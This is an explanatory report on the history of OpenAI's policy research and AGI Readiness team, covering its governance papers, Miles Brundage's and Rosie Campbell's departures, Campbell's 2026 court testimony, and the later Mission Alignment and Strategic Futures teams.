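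By 2026, OpenAI's safety organisation was responsible for at least some of this work. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned because he thought the company was not careful enough. He is probably the same Robinson who was head of policy planning in 2024. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside testers. Neither statement shows who now runs the red teaming programme or signs off the system cards.

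### The research papers

Much of the team's published research was about how outsiders can check what an AI company tells them, a problem the system cards left unsolved. Brundage was the first author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which he wrote with dozens of people from universities, companies and nonprofits. It proposed ten ways to make developers' claims verifiable. One was to pay bounties to people who find biases or safety flaws, as software companies already do for security bugs. It also recommended independent audits and red teaming, two years before the DALL·E 2 exercise.

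*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or software because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Advanced chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to supply and regulators can count, and very few companies make them. Girish Sastry of OpenAI was the first author, and his co-authors included Brundage and several researchers from outside institutes. They proposed, among other things, an international registry of AI chips, so that governments would know who had enough to train the most powerful systems. They also warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and suggested leaving small-scale computing alone.

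*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that the most capable models might develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly and spread quickly after release. It called on governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have the means to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote it with two dozen or so co-authors from universities, nonprofits and several AI companies, including OpenAI. Licensing can protect established companies from new competitors, so a proposal partly written by OpenAI staff invites suspicion, and the paper acknowledged the risk that industry would capture the regulator. Brundage is a co-author, but his Institute for Progress profile lists frontier regulation among the subjects on which he "advised" research, and trustworthy AI and computing power among those where he "led or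 co-led" it.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) was aimed at companies that build and use AI agents, which are systems that pursue complicated goals with little supervision. Yonadav Shavit of OpenAI was the first author, and his colleagues Brundage, Campbell and O'Keefe were among the co-authors. They suggested, for example, that an agent should need a person's approval before it takes an action that is costly or hard to reverse, and that someone should always be able to shut it down. They also warned that users who have to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests.

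The team's best-known economic paper, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), was written by Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, Sam Manning of both OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenResearch, and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. Brundage was not an author. The title is a pun suggesting that generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, may be general-purpose technologies like the steam engine. The researchers had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up American jobs. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. They did not predict how many of those workers would lose their jobs.

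## How did policy research become AGI Readiness, and why did it end?

Brundage's group took its last name, AGI Readiness, at some point between about February and October 2024. The earlier limit comes from an undated episode of the podcast Knowledge Distillation, which introduced Rosie Campbell as a member of OpenAI's policy research team. Its details fit a recording in late February or early March 2024: Campbell, who joined OpenAI in mid-2021, said she had been there for about two and a half years; the programme notes mention Sora, a video generator that OpenAI first showed in February 2024; and the British host was surprised that it was still light just after five in the afternoon. Policy Research then had a sub-team called Collective Alignment, which worked on whose values OpenAI's models should follow.

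The team had been renamed AGI Readiness by 23 October 2024, when Brundage announced that he was leaving. The change must have come some time earlier, because he wrote that the economists had been part of AGI Readiness "until recently". He probably became Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness at about the same time as the team was renamed, though he did not say when he received the title.

Some press reports date the team too early. SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article about Campbell's 2026 testimony, says OpenAI had two long-term safety teams when she arrived in 2021, including her own, which worked on preparing the world for superhuman AI. But in the podcast, Campbell said she started on the product side, where she wrote usage rules for the API and set up monitoring, and moved to policy research only about a year before the interview. Either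 the reporter or Campbell seems to have applied the 2024 name to her whole time at the company.

### What the adviser did

As Senior Advisor, Brundage still managed a team, but he said his advice was for OpenAI's executives and board. He told them what he thought the company needed to do and where the gaps were, but they could ignore him.

Brundage wrote that the new job led him to think more explicitly about both OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful systems and the world's readiness to manage them, "including via regulating OpenAI and other companies". He could work on OpenAI's readiness from inside, where he knew the people and the plans. Working on the world's readiness was more awkward because it required him to think about how governments should constrain his employer, and he concluded that he could do this better from outside.

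He also disliked the term AGI, which he called overloaded. It encourages people to think of a single threshold, and OpenAI's own definition sets one at outperforming humans at most valuable work. Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean roughly being able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". By this definition, a company can be ready for this year's model but not for next year's. His team was working out the details of a "levels of AI" framework, which would describe progress in steps, and he hoped that he and OpenAI would soon publish a paper on it. These steps could help a company decide in advance what safeguards each one requires, though Brundage did not explain how OpenAI would use them.

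In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) described Brundage's job as shrinking over the years from safety testing and current governance questions to an exclusive focus on a possible superhuman AGI. This seems partly right, since Meyer also reported that Brundage had lost some of his near-term policy research to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, the executives who dealt with governments. But "exclusive" is an overstatement, because the team included economists until shortly before the end, and Campbell's policy work covered AI agents and tests for dangerous abilities, which were practical problems in 2024.

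### "Not ready"

Brundage concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Brundage distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, since not all the safeguards for a system are needed before it exists. He wrote that whether OpenAI and the world were on track depended on how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how fast AI improved and how difficult safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

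Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a critical article on his departure, called this clarification "less than reassuring". That is fair, because if the leaders agreed that they were unprepared, the obvious question is what they were doing about it. Brundage named the factors that would decide whether the company would be ready in time, but did not estimate its chances.

### Why Brundage left

In his farewell post, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. The most concrete was that he could not publish on all the subjects he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and its staff reviewed its publications from so many angles. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also lacked time for research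 he considered important.

He also wanted to be more independent. He was sure working at OpenAI had biased him somewhat, and he knew outsiders discounted what he said because of his employer. They often dismissed warnings about rapid progress as hype when they came from a company that sells AI. This bothered him more than it once would have. A few years earlier, he had told effective altruists that predicting when AI would gain particular abilities was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many good policies don't depend on the date. He had since concluded that most policymakers act only when a problem looks urgent, so someone they trust has to show them that it is.

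Finally, he said that he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. By his own account, he had largely finished telling the executives and the board about the gaps, but the gaps remained. Obsolete quoted a commenter on X who argued that Brundage could hardly have run out of things to say, so he must have seen that the executives weren't listening. That's a reasonable guess, but he may also have thought that he had made his case and that the next useful audience was in Congress or Brussels.

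Obsolete described Brundage's departure in the context of OpenAI's turn towards business. The company had just raised $6.6 billion, and investors reportedly required it to restructure as a for-profit corporation to keep the money. Brundage said he had been concerned when OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, because its nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He accepted the change after looking at the safeguards in the new structure and finding that many of his colleagues shared his worry. By late 2024 the structure was in question and most of those colleagues had left. Obsolete counted 29 OpenAI authors on four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. By then, five of them were still at the company.

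This evidence is circumstantial. Brundage did not give the restructuring as a reason, and Obsolete acknowledged that five years is a very long time in a start-up. Fortune offered a more ordinary explanation: fast-growing technology companies often hire senior people above or around their early employees, which Silicon Valley calls "getting layered". Meyer suggested that losing the economists to a newly hired chief economist might have been the final straw for Brundage, who did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

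Brundage had reasons to be tactful. He listed Sam Altman among those who had commented on drafts of his post, and OpenAI had offered him money, computing credits and early access to models for his future work. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. Obsolete suggested that someone who is unhappy with a company's approach to safety, but thinks it can still improve, may also keep quiet to avoid scaring off other careful people. But under that theory, praise for OpenAI would be as much evidence of discontent as criticism. Brundage's complaint about publishing is the best-supported explanation, because he made it openly in a post that was otherwise kind to the company.

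Brundage was less diplomatic in rejecting the idea that democracies should race autocracies to build advanced AI, a position that Obsolete said Altman had been promoting. He argued that this thinking makes everyone more likely to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's chips. He expected Western countries to stay ahead of China, but he thought cooperation would be essential because autocratic countries had enough computing hardware, and were making enough progress on algorithms, to build very capable systems anyway.

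In a separate message to colleagues, he urged them to raise concerns even when it was hard, and said people usually overestimate the downsides. He also said decisions about "internal deployment" (the company's own use of its models) would become more important over time. OpenAI was about to break up the team he had led to push for good policy positions, but he still recommended working there in most cases. He thought some policy research was better done elsewhere, but that the company needed people inside who would push for such positions.

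### The end of the team

The economic research team, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, who had held the same title at the US Department of Commerce. Brundage was handing some projects to Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who was building a new team called Mission Alignment. The remaining staff would be "distributed among other teams".

It is unclear whether OpenAI dissolved the team because its leader was leaving or whether he left partly because the team was already breaking up. The economists had left AGI Readiness before the announcement, which slightly favours the second explanation.

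Campbell resigned soon afterwards. In a farewell message to colleagues, she wrote that with Brundage gone and the team disbanded, she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside. She was grateful that the company had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", such as work on digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences). It hurt that she could not see a place to continue this work at OpenAI. She was also unsettled by changes over the previous year and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture.

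She reminded her colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and said that current safety methods might not be enough for the far more powerful systems OpenAI expected within the decade. Her message is better evidence about the effect of the dissolution than Brundage's post, because he had chosen to work elsewhere while she was looking for a way to carry on.

Others seem to have reached the same conclusion. OpenAI had planned to move Campbell's team to other jobs at the company, but according to SarkariForms, she testified that about half of them left instead. That figure relies on her memory, and it may mean little if the team was small.

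### Campbell in court

Campbell testified on 7 May 2026 as a witness called by Elon Musk's lawyers in his lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*, reported that a former member of the safety team had described OpenAI drifting from its mission of developing AGI safely.

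She told the jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. After the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, she worried that its new members had less experience with safety than those they replaced. Brundage was more positive about the board, but he was writing about recent additions almost a year later, so the two may have had different people in mind. She said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without the kind of work her team had done.

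Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both AGI Readiness and Superalignment, a team that worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control. The timing is wrong for Superalignment, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness five months later.

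A lawyer cross-examining Campbell asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. OpenAI's best defence is that it cannot fulfil its mission without the commercial business that pays for the computers. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed the computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

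Her answer makes sense if the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. A team that studies risks and advises on policy needs few chips. But OpenAI had always hoped to build AGI itself, and some safety research needs many chips too. The company had promised Superalignment a fifth of its computing power, but the team never got it, according to Fortune's reporting, which Obsolete cited. Computing power may have been necessary for the mission but not sufficient, because someone still had to decide how much of it to spend on safety.

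Parts of her testimony helped OpenAI. According to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, she said that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety. She had also signed the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return, though she said she did so because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. Her colleagues might then have ended up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. These admissions make her more credible because they went against the interests of the side that had called her.

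The jury rejected Musk's suit less than two weeks later (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was ruling on Musk's legal claims, so we can learn little from the verdict about whether OpenAI was right to dissolve the team.

### Mission Alignment and Strategic Futures

The Mission Alignment team, whose job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, inherited some of Brundage's projects but lasted less than a year and a half. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead it. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

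Achiam became chief futurist that February. OpenAI wanted him to study how AI would reshape society and to produce analysis that would help institutions prepare, which sounds much like what Brundage had called the world's readiness. Achiam described the role as new and experimental. He announced his resignation after about five months, with 24 July 2026 as his last day, according to *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He was to have a short handover with Dean Ball, who had just joined the company.

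Ball had been the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reported that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, which would shape the company's policy on the most advanced AI and its internal governance. He said in an interview before starting, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that the team would look six to twelve months ahead and work out what positions OpenAI should take. He pointed out that a year earlier hardly anyone in AI policy had been talking about children's safety or data centres' electricity use. He expected to spend much of his time with technical staff, and he distinguished his team from Global Affairs, which does the company's lobbying.

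Much of this resembles Brundage's old job. Brundage had called Policy Research an internal think tank, and Ball wanted his team to do work good enough that, if the team were independent, it would be among the country's most interesting think tanks. Ball also shared Brundage's concern with internal deployment. He argued that most AI rules take effect when a company releases a model to the public, but that many of the important decisions will be about models the company uses only internally, perhaps to build their successors.

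The main difference is whom the work is for. Brundage's idea of readiness included the world's ability to regulate OpenAI. Ball wanted AI to turn out well for "the country and the world", but he also said he would help set the strategy of one company among competitors. He would sit on an internal body of researchers, policy staff and others that decides on policy and some governance matters. Brundage mentioned no such seat when he described his own role.

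Ball also negotiated the right to write in public without OpenAI reviewing his work first, a freedom Brundage had found lacking. He expected to use it to explain his disagreements with the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Axios that such disagreement would be a good thing. But nobody had yet tested the arrangement when Ball described it, and he spoke only of his own writing, so his staff may face the kind of review that wore Brundage down.

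In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that companies cut corners partly because they cannot tell whether their rivals are being careful. He now works on that problem as head of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to the Center for a New American Security, he also sits on the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act.
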